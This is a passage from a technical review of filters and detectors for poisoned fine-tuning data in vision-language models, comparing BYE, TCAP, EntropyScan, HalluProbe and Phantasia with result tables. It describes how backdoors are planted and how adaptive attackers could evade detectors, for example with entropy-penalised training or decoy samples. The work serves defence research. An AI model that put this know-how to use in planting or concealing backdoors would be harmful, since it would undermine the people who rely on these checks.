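$$\bar H(x,q) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l\in S} H_l(x,q).$$

The filter works only if the trial model learns the backdoor, because a successful attack on that model exposes the poisons. The outlier filters for CLIP training data have the same requirement for the same reason.

Most of the added computation comes from the second training run. On ScienceQA, Rong and colleagues trained for three passes over 6,218 examples in batches of 16, or about 1,170 weight updates, and retraining on the filtered data takes about 1,050 more. The defender also has to run every training example through the tuned model once, though only as far as the first answer token. Altogether, the computation slightly more than doubles. A company that fine-tunes models for customers would need this extra computation for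 every dataset it checks, including the clean ones.

### Eight tests with a black square

Rong and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) and InternVL2.5 (8 billion) on four datasets. They took 6,218 training examples from ScienceQA and 10,000 from each of the others. They used a 10% poisoning rate, with the same black-square examples on which they tested ZIP, the diffusion purifier.

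The first table shows how well the filter found the poisons. The counts in the last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the precision, the recall and the size of each dataset.

| Model and dataset | Precision | Recall | Poisons missed | Clean examples discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 98.82% | 94.69% | 33 of 622 | 7 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 99.87% | 86.40% | 136 of 1,000 | 1 |
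| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 95.82% | 80.30% | 197 of 1,000 | 35 |
| LLaVA, RSVQA | 99.80% | 99.40% | 6 of 1,000 | 2 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 92.40% | 97.91% | 13 of 622 | 50 |
| InternVL, IconQA | 98.91% | 91.00% | 90 of 1,000 | 10 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 95.74% | 82.00% | 180 of 1,000 | 36 |
| InternVL, RSVQA | 99.11% | 99.80% | 2 of 1,000 | 9 |

The second table compares models trained without a defence with models retrained after filtering. Clean performance is CIDEr for Flickr30k and accuracy for the other datasets.

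| Model and dataset | ASR | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 97.32% → 0.05% | 91.72 → 89.64 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 87.85% → 0.00% | 80.51 → 83.39 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 82.80% → 1.40% | 71.03 → 70.62 |
| LLaVA, RSVQA | 99.90% → 0.00% | 72.01 → 72.81 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.12% → 8.97% | 91.47 → 92.07 |
| InternVL, IconQA | 92.13% → 6.87% | 89.96 → 89.98 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 76.60% → 12.40% | 48.55 → 47.17 |
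| InternVL, RSVQA | 99.76% → 7.18% | 65.21 → 66.09 |

When Rong and colleagues instead discarded a random 20% of the examples, the ASR stayed above 76% in all eight settings, so the improvement did not come from having less data. ZIP also left a higher ASR than BYE in all eight settings.

Filtering barely reduced clean performance. The largest drop was 2.08 points, for LLaVA on ScienceQA, and losing about seven clean examples out of 5,600 cannot explain it. Ordinary variation between training runs is a more likely cause, since LLaVA also gained 2.88 points on IconQA after filtering.

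BYE computes its score from the image and the question without checking the answer, so it might catch poisons with plausible false answers, which a text search for the attacker's fixed phrase would miss. But a model may need to attend to more of the image to give a plausible answer, which could weaken the attention collapse.

### Why recall did not predict the attack success rate

The ScienceQA result described earlier was repeated on all four datasets. BYE had higher recall with InternVL than with LLaVA, but InternVL also had the higher ASR. On IconQA, BYE left 136 poisoned samples in LLaVA's data, and the ASR was zero.

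One reason may be that the missed poisons were unusually weak. In every setting, the filter's recall was within six percentage points of the ASR before filtering. With LLaVA on IconQA, for example, the backdoor worked on 87.85% of triggered test inputs and the filter caught 86.40% of the poisons. This suggests that BYE catches the poisons whose trigger works on the trial model and misses those whose trigger fails. Perhaps the trigger fails when the black square lies on a dark part of the picture. The next model would also learn the trigger poorly from the missed examples.

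The poisons left after filtering may also have been too few for LLaVA to learn the trigger. They made up about 1.5% of its IconQA data, and in the *BackdoorVLM* benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 did not learn a patch trigger at all when the poison rate was about 1%.

Neither explanation accounts for InternVL. On RSVQA, only about two poisons remained among 9,000 examples, but the model still produced "Backdoor Attack!" on about 718 of 10,004 triggered test images. Two examples seen three times each seem too few to teach that response. If the second training run started from the first run's weights, part of the original backdoor could have survived. One could test this by removing every poison using the true labels and retraining, as Li and colleagues did in their tests of TraceGuard. If the ASR stayed near 7%, the missed poisons would not be the cause.

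### How much depends on the cutoff

Rong and colleagues varied the minimum separation index and remeasured detection. Precision and recall at a minimum of 2.0 match those of LLaVA on ScienceQA. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Minimum index | 0 (all layers) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.13% | 67.78% | 96.90% | 97.75% | 98.82% | 96.74% |
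| Recall | 95.17% | 94.52% | 90.66% | 90.82% | 94.69% | 95.65% |
| F1 | 63.93% | 78.95% | 93.68% | 94.16% | 96.71% | 96.19% |

Using every layer would discard about 640 clean examples instead of seven. With a minimum index of 3.0, no layer qualifies and the filter cannot flag anything. The best layer must therefore have an index between 2.5 and 3.0, not far above the default cutoff. A subtler trigger or fewer poisons might leave every layer below 2.0, and the defender could mistake the dataset for clean.

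The default cutoff of 2.0 gave the highest F1 in this test, but a defender cannot tune the cutoff this way on real data, because calculating F1 requires knowing which examples are poisoned. The same value worked in the other seven settings, which is reassuring, though all of them used the same trigger and poison rate.

The choice of clustering method in step 6 matters much less. K-means, a simpler algorithm that assigns each example to the nearer of two centres, had an F1 within about three points of the Gaussian mixture's in every setting. A fixed cutoff of 4.5 nats did far worse, with F1 scores between 27% and 72%. The normal range of entropy evidently differs between models and datasets, so the cutoff has to come from the data.

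### Moved, textured and multiple patches

Rong and colleagues also tested other triggers with LLaVA and ScienceQA. They put the black square at a random position in each image, replaced it with a fine checkerboard, or placed patches at several points on a grid. The table again includes approximate counts.

| Trigger | Precision | Recall | Poisons missed | Clean examples discarded | ASR | Accuracy |
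|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square, centre | 98.82% | 94.69% | 33 | 7 | 0.05% | 89.64% |
| Black square, random position | 92.93% | 93.08% | 43 | 44 | 0.19% | 89.59% |
| Checkerboard, centre | 80.10% | 95.81% | 26 | 148 | 0.04% | 87.95% |
| Several patches | 78.81% | 88.56% | 71 | 148 | 1.16% | 87.95% |

The backdoor remained very weak in every case. The filter made many more mistakes with the checkerboard and the multiple patches, but discarding 148 clean examples still removed less than 3% of the clean data.

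Testing with randomly placed patches shows that BYE does not depend on the patch being in a known location. This follows from the formula, which gives the same entropy wherever attention is concentrated.

Rong and colleagues intended the multiple patches to imitate an attacker who knows about BYE and tries to disperse the model's attention, but a few small patches disperse it only a little. If four patches cover four tokens each and share all the attention equally, the entropy is $\ln 16 = 2.77$ nats. With nine patches it is 3.58, still well below the 6.36 of evenly spread attention. Reaching 4.5 nats would take about 90 equally weighted tokens, or nearly a sixth of the image. The model may also learn to rely on one of the patches, in which case adding more would not help the attacker.

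### An attacker who optimises against the entropy score

In all of these tests, the attacker chose a trigger in advance and never measured its entropy. A more serious attacker could download LLaVA, poison some data, carry out BYE's trial run and check the scores. The attacker could then change the trigger's size, contrast or shape and repeat the process, keeping the versions that still plant the backdoor but have ordinary entropy. These triggers could still draw some attention. In the earlier example, a patch that drew half of the attention had an entropy of 4.56 nats, and some clean images may score that low.

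Such an attacker could also start with a trigger that covers the whole image. Liu and colleagues later found that BYE often fails on these triggers, and also on patches with some newer VLMs.

The closest published test of an attack on attention entropy concerns EntropyScan, which examines a finished model instead of its training data. It shows 200 clean photographs to the suspect model and to the official version of the same model. For each photograph, it measures how the first layer of the language model distributes attention over the image, using a different formula called Tsallis entropy. With the setting that Ge and colleagues chose, this is

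$$H_2 = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2.$$

The result is 0.998 when attention is spread evenly over 576 tokens and 0.75 when it is spread evenly over four. EntropyScan then calculates an AUC for how well the deviations from the official model's average separate the two models, where 0.5 means no separation. It flags the suspect model if the AUC is at least 0.8.

Ge and colleagues tested EntropyScan on 96 poisoned models and 96 models fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. It flagged none of the clean models and about 97% of the poisoned ones, averaged over the types of attack. It even flagged most of the models poisoned with Shadowcast, whose images contain no patch. For these models, the AUC rose from 0.766 at a poison rate of 0.14%, where the attack rarely worked, to 1.000 at 5.71%. EntropyScan could warn a developer that something in the data is wrong, but it cannot identify the responsible examples,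 and these results do not show that BYE would find them.

For the adaptive test, the attacker controlled the training and added a penalty for unusual entropy to the Shadowcast loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(H_2 - \mu_{\text{benign}})^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\mu_{\text{benign}}$ is the typical entropy of a clean model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

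| Penalty $\lambda$ | ASR | EntropyScan AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.9% | 0.906 |
| 1 | 81.4% | 0.874 |
| 3 | 78.3% | 0.889 |
| 5 | 74.8% | 0.860 |
| 10 | 70.3% | 0.813 |

Ge and colleagues read this as a conflict between hiding the attack and keeping it effective. The ASR fell by more than ten points, which gives their reading some support. But an attack that works 70% of the time is still serious, and the AUC was already close to the cutoff of 0.8. If 0.813 is an average over several models, some of those models probably escaped detection. The AUC was also still falling at the strongest penalty they tried.

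As with the adaptive attack on the outlier filters, an attacker who only supplies data could not add this penalty and would have to achieve the same effect through the images. That is harder, but BYE measures entropy on the poisoned images, which the attacker supplies, whereas EntropyScan uses clean photographs that the attacker does not alter.

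## Tri-Component Attention Profiling and the limits of attention entropy

BYE flags examples with low attention entropy as poisoned, an approach that is suited to triggers occupying one small spot in the image. Liu and colleagues presented an alternative, Tri-Component Attention Profiling (TCAP), at ICML in 2026. TCAP measures how the model divides its attention among the system instructions, the image and the user's question, regardless of where in the image the attention falls.

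On ScienceQA with a blended trigger, TCAP caught 93% to 98% of the poisoned samples across three recent VLMs, while BYE caught 0% to 54%. The experiments cover a narrower range of cases than Liu and colleagues suggest when they call the shift in attention a universal fingerprint of backdoors. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) later tested attacks that TCAP usually missed.

### Why entropy need not fall

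Liu and colleagues consider an idealised model that uses all of its image attention to recognise the trigger. Let $\alpha_{\text{vis}}$ be the share of attention that goes to the image, $T$ the number of image tokens, and $|S_{\text{trig}}|$ the number of those tokens that contain the trigger. Entropy is highest when the attention is spread evenly over the available tokens, which gives an upper limit for each kind of trigger:

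$$H_{\text{patch}} \lesssim \alpha_{\text{vis}} \ln\frac{|S_{\text{trig}}|}{\alpha_{\text{vis}}}, \qquad H_{\text{global}} \le \alpha_{\text{vis}} \ln\frac{T}{\alpha_{\text{vis}}}.$$

If half the attention goes to an image of 576 tokens, the entropy can be at most about 1.04 nats for a patch that covers four tokens and 3.52 nats for a trigger that covers the whole image.

The second limit also applies to clean images, so it shows only that the entropy need not fall. A model might recognise a blended picture by one distinctive part, as *BackdoorVLM* proposes, and concentrate its attention there. However, Liu and colleagues found that blended triggers sometimes raised the entropy above its normal level. BYE discards the group of examples with lower entropy, so in those cases it discards clean examples and keeps the poisoned ones.

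### BYE on five triggers and three newer models

Liu and colleagues tested five visual attacks:

- BadNet places a small fixed patch, such as a checkerboard, at one spot in the image.
- Blend mixes a faint second picture into the whole image.
- SIG adds a faint sine wave across the image.
- WaNet warps the image slightly, always in the same smooth pattern.
- FTrojan changes the middle and high frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses.

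They poisoned 10% of the 6,218 ScienceQA training examples, always with the answer "Backdoor Attack!", and fine-tuned each VLM with LoRA. The table gives BYE's F1, with precision / recall in brackets, all in percent.

| Attack | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 97.87 (99.67 / 96.14) | 6.71 (6.14 / 7.40) | 25.05 (14.53 / 99.87) |
| Blend | 0.00 (0.00 / 0.00) | 2.82 (1.57 / 14.31) | 15.88 (9.30 / 54.18) |
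| SIG | 9.94 (8.62 / 11.74) | 7.72 (7.17 / 8.36) | 9.80 (5.72 / 34.24) |
| WaNet | 4.01 (3.52 / 4.66) | 8.44 (4.67 / 43.89) | 16.64 (9.67 / 59.65) |
| FTrojan | 9.58 (11.23 / 8.36) | 9.20 (8.42 / 10.13) | 17.30 (10.11 / 59.97) |

Flagging examples at random would give a precision of about 10%, and BYE fell below that in 11 of the 15 cases. A faulty implementation of BYE is unlikely to explain these results, because its score on patches with InternVL2.5 is close to the 95.08% that Rong and colleagues reported for the same model and dataset.

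On patches, BYE missed most of the poisons with LLaVA-NeXT. With Qwen3-VL, it caught nearly all of them but also discarded about 3,650 of the 5,600 clean examples. Liu and colleagues conclude that newer models do not necessarily show attention collapse. The LLaVA-NeXT result supports this, but Qwen3-VL's attention may well have collapsed on the poisons while BYE put the cutoff between poisoned and clean examples in the wrong place.

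BYE's worst result was on blended triggers with LLaVA-NeXT. Judging from its precision and recall, it kept only about 16 clean examples and about 530 of the 622 poisoned ones. The model retrained on this data gave the attacker's phrase on 100% of triggered inputs and answered none of the ordinary test questions correctly. A defender would probably notice that the filter had removed nine tenths of the data.

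### How the model divides its attention

TCAP starts with the same trial run as BYE and also uses the attention at the first answer token. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. BYE averages the heads in a layer, but TCAP treats them separately because only a few react to a trigger.

For each head $h$ in layer $l$, TCAP adds up the weights on three groups of tokens:

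$$\boldsymbol\alpha^{l,h} = (\alpha_{\text{sys}},\, \alpha_{\text{vis}},\, \alpha_{\text{txt}}), \qquad \alpha_c = \sum_{i\in S_c} a_i^{l,h}.$$

The groups are the system instructions, the image and the user's question. The first group also includes the fixed markers that the chat format puts around the other two. The three shares sum to 1.

BYE's normalised entropy measures how attention is spread within the image, regardless of how much attention the image receives. TCAP measures the image's total share instead, so a rise from 25% to 70% registers as the same change whether the extra attention goes to four image tokens or to all of them.

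In poisoned examples, some heads in the deeper layers moved attention from the system instructions to the image, while others did the reverse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first group detects the trigger and the second keeps the output coherent once the trigger's information is inside the network. They did not test this by disabling either group, so these roles are a hypothesis.

### Choosing the heads

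TCAP then looks for heads whose share of attention on the system instructions separates a minority of examples from the rest. It uses this share because the instructions are the same in every example and the attacker cannot alter them. The attacker can still influence the share indirectly, since drawing more attention to the image or the question can leave less for the instructions.

For each head, TCAP rescales the shares to the range 0 to 1 and fits mixtures of one to five Gaussian curves. It chooses the number of curves by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. BYE always fits two curves. When few examples are poisoned, the second peak can be hard to see, and a two-curve fit may split the clean examples into two groups instead.

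It next divides the curves into a small suspicious group and a background group, and scores the head by how little they overlap:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\epsilon + \int \min\{t(x),\, b(x)\}\,dx}.$$

Here $t(x)$ is the combined height of the suspicious curves at $x$, $b(x)$ is that of the background curves, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The area under each curve equals the share of examples it accounts for. TCAP searches the last eight layers and keeps the ten highest-scoring heads.

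The formula favours very small groups. The overlap cannot exceed the suspicious group's share of the data, so a meaningless group containing 0.1% of the examples scores close to 1,000 or higher, even if it lies entirely inside the background. A real backdoor group containing 10% of the examples, with an overlap of 0.002, scores only about 500. This may be one reason the method works badly when it searches too many layers.

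### Weighing votes by reliability

Each of the ten heads votes on every example, marking it "poisoned" if the fitted curves give it more than a 0.0001 probability of belonging to the suspicious group. This threshold is very low, so the method relies on combining the votes well.

TCAP does this with the Dawid-Skene model, a 1979 method for combining the judgements of observers who make mistakes. The algorithm starts with a rough guess about which examples are poisoned and estimates how often each head votes correctly on the poisoned and clean ones. It uses those error rates to revise the guess and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. If $\pi$ is the estimated share of poisons and $v_h$ is the vote of head $h$, the odds that an example is poisoned are

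$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_h \frac{P(v_h \mid \text{poisoned})}{P(v_h \mid \text{clean})}.$$

Suppose 10% of the data is poisoned and there are three heads. The reliable head votes "poisoned" for 95% of poisoned examples and 1% of clean ones. The two noisy heads each vote "poisoned" for 60% of poisoned examples and 40% of clean ones. If only the reliable head votes "poisoned" for an example, a majority vote would label it clean. The formula gives odds of $\frac{1}{9}\times 95\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 \approx 4.7$ that the example is poisoned, or a probability of 82%. TCAP discards it because this is above 50%.

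The formula assumes that heads make mistakes independently. Heads in the same network probably share some mistakes, which would push these probabilities too close to 0 or 1. After removing the flagged examples, the defender fine-tunes the model again on the rest.

### What TCAP caught and what survived

The next table gives TCAP's scores on the same ScienceQA attacks, in the same format.

| Attack | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
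|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.00 (100.00 / 100.00) | 99.92 (100.00 / 99.84) | 96.43 (97.22 / 95.66) |
| Blend | 98.34 (100.00 / 96.73) | 98.85 (100.00 / 97.72) | 95.04 (97.18 / 92.99) |
| SIG | 92.11 (100.00 / 85.37) | 89.74 (98.82 / 82.19) | 86.81 (97.64 / 78.14) |
| WaNet | 99.20 (99.04 / 99.36) | 81.64 (97.55 / 70.20) | 93.41 (97.05 / 90.03) |
| FTrojan | 85.24 (89.91 / 81.03) | 88.23 (87.30 / 89.18) | 82.93 (88.25 / 78.22) |

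TCAP discarded few clean examples in any of these tests, but it missed many poisons from the fainter attacks. Its 70.20% recall on WaNet with LLaVA-NeXT means about 185 poisons remained, roughly 3% of the filtered data. Blend is the only visual attack for which Liu and colleagues report the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining, so it is unclear whether the missed SIG, WaNet and FTrojan poisons would still have produced a backdoor.

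For Blend, they filtered and retrained on the same five datasets they had used to test the diffusion purifier SampDetox. The table gives ASR, with clean performance in brackets.

| Dataset | InternVL2.5, BYE | InternVL2.5, TCAP | LLaVA-NeXT, BYE | LLaVA-NeXT, TCAP | Qwen3-VL, BYE | Qwen3-VL, TCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 91.42 (89.49) | 0.15 (96.93) | 100.00 (0.00) | 0.05 (89.44) | 72.43 (87.70) | 15.62 (96.68) |
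| PhD | 14.40 (82.37) | 0.00 (89.10) | 100.00 (0.00) | 0.67 (87.23) | 64.37 (90.57) | 0.00 (90.27) |
| DocVQA | 100.00 (13.84) | 2.84 (60.10) | 100.00 (28.88) | 2.56 (31.36) | 67.26 (90.14) | 0.33 (90.57) |
| Recap-COCO | 54.13 (60.91) | 0.17 (61.19) | 94.13 (63.38) | 3.40 (64.46) | 87.40 (65.07) | 0.00 (65.94) |
| SEED-Bench | 63.57 (74.27) | 0.03 (78.17) | 95.37 (68.50) | 6.17 (72.17) | 47.07 (79.87) | 0.37 (81.27) |

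TCAP brought the ASR below 7% in 14 of the 15 cases. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the poisoned data, clean performance fell by more than one point only once, when InternVL2.5's caption score on Recap-COCO dropped from 65.35 to 61.19.

The exception was Qwen3-VL on ScienceQA, where the ASR remained at 15.62%. TCAP missed about 44 of the 622 poisons there, leaving a poison rate of about 0.8%. The *BackdoorVLM* results at a rate of about 1% suggest that this can be enough to implant a backdoor with a blended trigger but not with a patch, so a filter needs higher recall against blended triggers.

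TCAP also works when the trigger is in the question, which BYE was not designed to handle. With the prefix "Hello!" as the trigger on ScienceQA, TCAP found every poisoned sample without a false alarm, and the ASR fell to zero on all three models. A harder attack, HiddenKiller, uses an unusual sentence structure as its trigger. On the PhD dataset, TCAP detected these poisoned samples with an F1 of 87.57% for InternVL2.5, 92.95% for LLaVA-NeXT and 99.94% for Qwen3-VL. The corresponding ASRs after retraining were 23.93%, 6.77% and 0.00%.

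### How much depends on the settings

Liu and colleagues removed one part of TCAP at a time and measured F1 on the blended trigger. They replaced head selection with an average of the attention shares over all the heads in each layer, and reliability weighting with an unweighted average of the votes.

| Version | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TCAP | 98.34% | 98.85% | 95.04% |
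| No head selection | 43.02% | 22.31% | 15.33% |
| All layers, not only deep ones | 67.21% | 31.94% | 11.02% |
| Always two curves | 65.57% | 48.53% | 54.25% |
| No reliability weighting | 51.70% | 63.10% | 63.01% |

Every part seems necessary, but the 31.94% figure is doubtful. It is hard to reconcile with a separate test of the layer setting, in which searching all layers still gave an F1 of 89.94% on Blend. That test's default results for Blend and SIG match those for LLaVA-NeXT.

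The number of heads matters a lot for SIG:

| Heads kept | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on Blend | 81.38% | 92.21% | 98.60% | 98.85% | 98.60% | 94.18% |
| F1 on SIG | 1.43% | 1.43% | 62.10% | 89.74% | 79.66% | 77.09% |

Ten heads gave the best result, but a defender cannot identify the best number on real data without knowing which examples are poisoned. Encouragingly, the same settings also worked on the other two models. The voting threshold mattered much less, and raising or lowering it tenfold changed the F1 on SIG by about two points at most.

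### Is the fingerprint universal?

Nearly all of these experiments used a poison rate of 10%. Liu and colleagues also tried other rates with LLaVA-NeXT on ScienceQA. At 5%, TCAP detected every BadNet poison without a false alarm, but its F1 on SIG was 81.79%, down from 89.74% at 10% and 93.34% at 20%. They did not test rates below 5% or vary the rate for Blend, the trigger an attacker could most plausibly use at 1%.

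The fixed output is a further limitation. For ScienceQA, the system prompt requires the model to answer directly with the letter of the correct option. "Backdoor Attack!" violates that instruction, so the shift of attention away from the system instructions may partly reflect the model learning to ignore them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the shift helps the attack bypass safety limits in the instructions, but the prompts they list for these tasks specify only the form of the answer. If the poisoned answer were a wrong letter, the model could still follow the required format, and TCAP might have a smaller shift to detect.

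Guo and colleagues changed both conditions by poisoning 5% of the data and using triggers that made the model replace one word, usually "person" with "dog", rather than produce a fixed sentence. They adapted TCAP and BYE to decide whether a whole model was backdoored, using 24 poisoned and 24 clean models for each attack and VLM. They scored each model by the share of training examples TCAP flagged and by the largest BYE separation index of any layer. The table gives F1 as TCAP / BYE.

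| Attack | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (patch) | 89.80 / 91.67 | 90.20 / 90.20 | 90.20 / 93.88 |
| VL-Trojan (image and text triggers) | 87.50 / 89.36 | 88.00 / 92.31 | 88.00 / 91.67 |
| Color backdoor (shift in colour) | 65.00 / 55.56 | 60.00 / 48.65 | 40.00 / 32.26 |
| VLOOD (training on unrelated data) | 68.29 / 93.88 | 52.63 / 88.00 | 30.30 / 89.36 |
| BadToken (swapped words) | 13.79 / 86.96 | 30.30 / 85.71 | 6.90 / 86.96 |
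| MTAttack (several targets) | 85.11 / 84.44 | 85.71 / 83.33 | 85.71 / 84.44 |

TCAP detected only 8 of the 72 models poisoned with BadToken, although the attack worked on more than 90% of triggered inputs. One possible reason is that TCAP measures attention only at the first token of the answer, and a swapped word usually comes later in a caption. But TCAP usually detected the patch attack, which swapped the same words.

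BYE did well on patches with LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL here, which seems to contradict the TCAP paper, though the different task may explain this. The separation index shows that a layer's entropies form two distinct groups, but not which group contains the poisoned examples. BYE could therefore detect that a model is backdoored and still discard the wrong examples.

Guo and colleagues were promoting their own detector, and they used TCAP for a task it was not designed for, so the table does not measure TCAP's recall as a filter. Still, a universal fingerprint should have appeared in the BadToken models too.

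TCAP also wrongly flagged three or four of the 24 clean models for each VLM. Liu and colleagues do not report how many examples their filter removes from a clean dataset, the kind a fine-tuning service would probably receive most often. TCAP sets no minimum separation score and always uses the ten best heads, so it may find a suspicious minority in any dataset. Mixed datasets could be especially difficult. If a customer combined many short yes/no questions with a few long questions about documents, the model would probably give the system instructions a different share of its attention for each kind. Each dataset in the TCAP experiments had a single task.

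No one seems to have tested TCAP against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could run the filter on a public VLM and keep only triggers and answers that leave the attention shares looking normal. They might also add harmless decoy samples with unusual attention, so that the filter selects its ten heads based on the decoys and misses the real poisons.

### Malicious answers that fit the picture

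Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, present a backdoor with no fixed phrase or target word. When the trigger is present, the model ignores the user's question $q$ and answers a hidden question $q_t$ that the attacker chose:

$$f(G(x,\tau),\, q) = f(x,\, q_t),$$

where $G(x,\tau)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger $\tau$ added. The trigger is faint random noise. In the captioning tests, the hidden instruction was to write an advertising slogan inspired by the scene, so a triggered photograph of a surfer produced a slogan about riding the waves. In the question-answering tests, the hidden question asked which colours were most prominent.

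These answers fit the picture but don't always address the question. In *Phantasia*'s examples, the model named a colour when asked about a cat's breed or the city in a photograph, which a user would notice at once. Tran and Nguyen also describe, but did not test, a more dangerous case in which a driving system names the second-closest object when asked for the closest.

The attacker in this scenario controls the model's training and distributes the finished model. First, a teacher copy of the model learns to answer the hidden question on triggered images. A student copy then learns to give the same answers when it receives the user's question. It is also trained to match the teacher's word probabilities and attention over the image. Because the teacher is answering a question about visible content, the student learns to attend to relevant objects rather than to a trigger. Training used 1,000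 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones.

On BLIP, an older VLM, the attack success rate (ASR) was 55.18% on the VQAv2 question set and 73.07% on OKVQA. On LLaVA, it was 43.12% on OKVQA. For slogans, the ASR was at most 20.42%, because the metric compares the wording with a reference and many different slogans suit the same picture. A language model judged that all of the outputs followed the hidden instruction.

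An attacker might be able to plant a similar backdoor by only supplying data, without controlling training. Tran and Nguyen compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on clean and poisoned pairs, without a teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 72.66% with BLIP on OKVQA and 41.05% with LLaVA, within about two points of the full attack. It is unclear whether this would work when far less than half of the data is poisoned.

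Tran and Nguyen tested two defences that act after training. ONION-R deletes words that make a sentence less natural according to a language model. It lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of TrojVLM, an attack that inserts a fixed sentence, from 98.20% to 1.80%, but left Phantasia's ASR unchanged because its answers already read naturally. STRIP-P mixes each test image with five others and checks whether the output stays suspiciously constant. It detected Phantasia when the hidden question called for a different form of answer from the user's question, such as two words instead of a full caption, but failed when the forms matched.

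*Phantasia* does not test any filter for training data. Its supplement claims that the attack evades attention-based defences, but the evidence is a set of attention maps that show the model focusing on the surfer, the waves and the board. BYE might find nothing unusual in such maps. They are weak evidence about TCAP, because a map of attention within the image does not show how much attention goes to the system instructions. The attack also requires the model to disregard the user's question, which could change how its attention is divided.

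### Comparing the whole model with a trusted copy

Attention entropy can still reveal poisoning when the trigger does not concentrate attention. EntropyScan, the method of Ge and colleagues that compares a suspect model with its official original, detected most models poisoned with Shadowcast, whose perturbations cover the whole image. It does not assume that poisoning lowers the entropy. For each clean test image $x$, it calculates

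$$Z(x) = \frac{E_{\text{suspect}}(x)-\mu_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad s(x) = |Z(x)-m|,$$

where $E_{\text{suspect}}$ is the suspect model's entropy, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ are the mean and standard deviation for the original model, and $m$ is the original's median score. The absolute value means that a rise in entropy counts as much as a fall.

For Shadowcast, the average AUC was 0.799 with Shannon entropy, the kind BYE uses, and 0.892 with Tsallis entropy. Only the Tsallis result exceeded EntropyScan's cutoff of 0.8. The first layer gave the clearest signal in 80 of 96 poisoned models, whereas TCAP searches only the last eight layers. The two methods measure different things, since EntropyScan examines clean images and TCAP examines the training examples themselves, including any triggers.

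EntropyScan took about four seconds to check a model on four GPUs. A fine-tuning service could therefore run it after every job and use a slower filter only when EntropyScan flags the model. The service would have the original model, but someone who downloads a model with no public original would not.

HalluProbe, Guo and colleagues' detector, works without an original model or the training data. It adds heavy noise to 100 ordinary photographs so that the model relies more on learned language patterns than on the picture. It then exaggerates the difference between the model's word scores for the noisy and clean images. In one example, a model with a "dog" backdoor described a skier as a dog in a blue jacket. HalluProbe flags a model if one hallucinated word appears much more often than the next most common one. Its F1 was between 86% and 96% in the tests where TCAP struggled. A Phantasia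 backdoor has no single target word, so HalluProbe would probably have much less to detect.

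## Frozen encoders, small adapters and the RobustIT training method

BYE and TCAP let a trial model learn the backdoor and then look for traces of it. A defender who controls the fine-tuning could instead try to keep the model from learning it. The method that takes the least computation would be to train fewer weights, which many developers already do for that reason.

The available measurements give little support to this idea. LLaVA-1.5 learned backdoors when its encoder was frozen, when it was trained with LoRA, and when only its connector was trained. RobustIT, a 2025 training method, adds two constraints to training. It nearly eliminated seven trigger attacks on a small VLM, but its ablations leave some doubt about why it works.

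### What freezing the encoder prevents

Training CLIP on poisoned captions can change how its encoder represents images. Freezing the encoder $F$ prevents this because every image keeps the embedding it had before fine-tuning. An attack can then use only differences between images that already appear in their embeddings.

Freezing the encoder may stop some weak triggers. *ProjLens* (2026), a study of how connectors store backdoors, trained only LLaVA-1.5's connector, using one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. The model learned to refuse requests in 91.80% of triggered tests when the trigger was faint noise over the whole image, but in only 7.65% when the noise was confined to a small region and 1.50% when the trigger was a small patch. A separate classifier also had trouble recognising the small patch in the connector's output. The encoder may have passed on too little of the patch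 for the connector to use, but the classifier examined the connector after training, so the weak signal could also be a result of the failed attack.

Freezing the encoder does not stop feature collision, because the embeddings the attacker computed in advance stay valid. Shadowcast succeeded with a frozen encoder and LoRA. Unfreezing the encoder might weaken the collision by changing the embeddings during training, but Shadowcast poisons also worked when crafted on a different encoder, so small changes would probably not stop the attack.

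Shadowcast does not always work against a frozen encoder. *BackdoorVLM* used it at a poison rate of about 1% to swap concepts from unrelated categories, and the attack success rate was 0.0% on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to Shadowcast's design, which suits similar concepts such as two politicians.

Freezing an encoder also preserves any backdoor already in it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) introduced BadVision, an attack that plants a backdoor in the encoder so that VLMs built on it inherit the backdoor. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured an ASR of 96.88% for BadVision on a VLM whose connector and language model the attacker had not modified.

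### Why a low-rank update can store a backdoor

LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a trained update,

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ with $r=8$ contain 65,536 between them.

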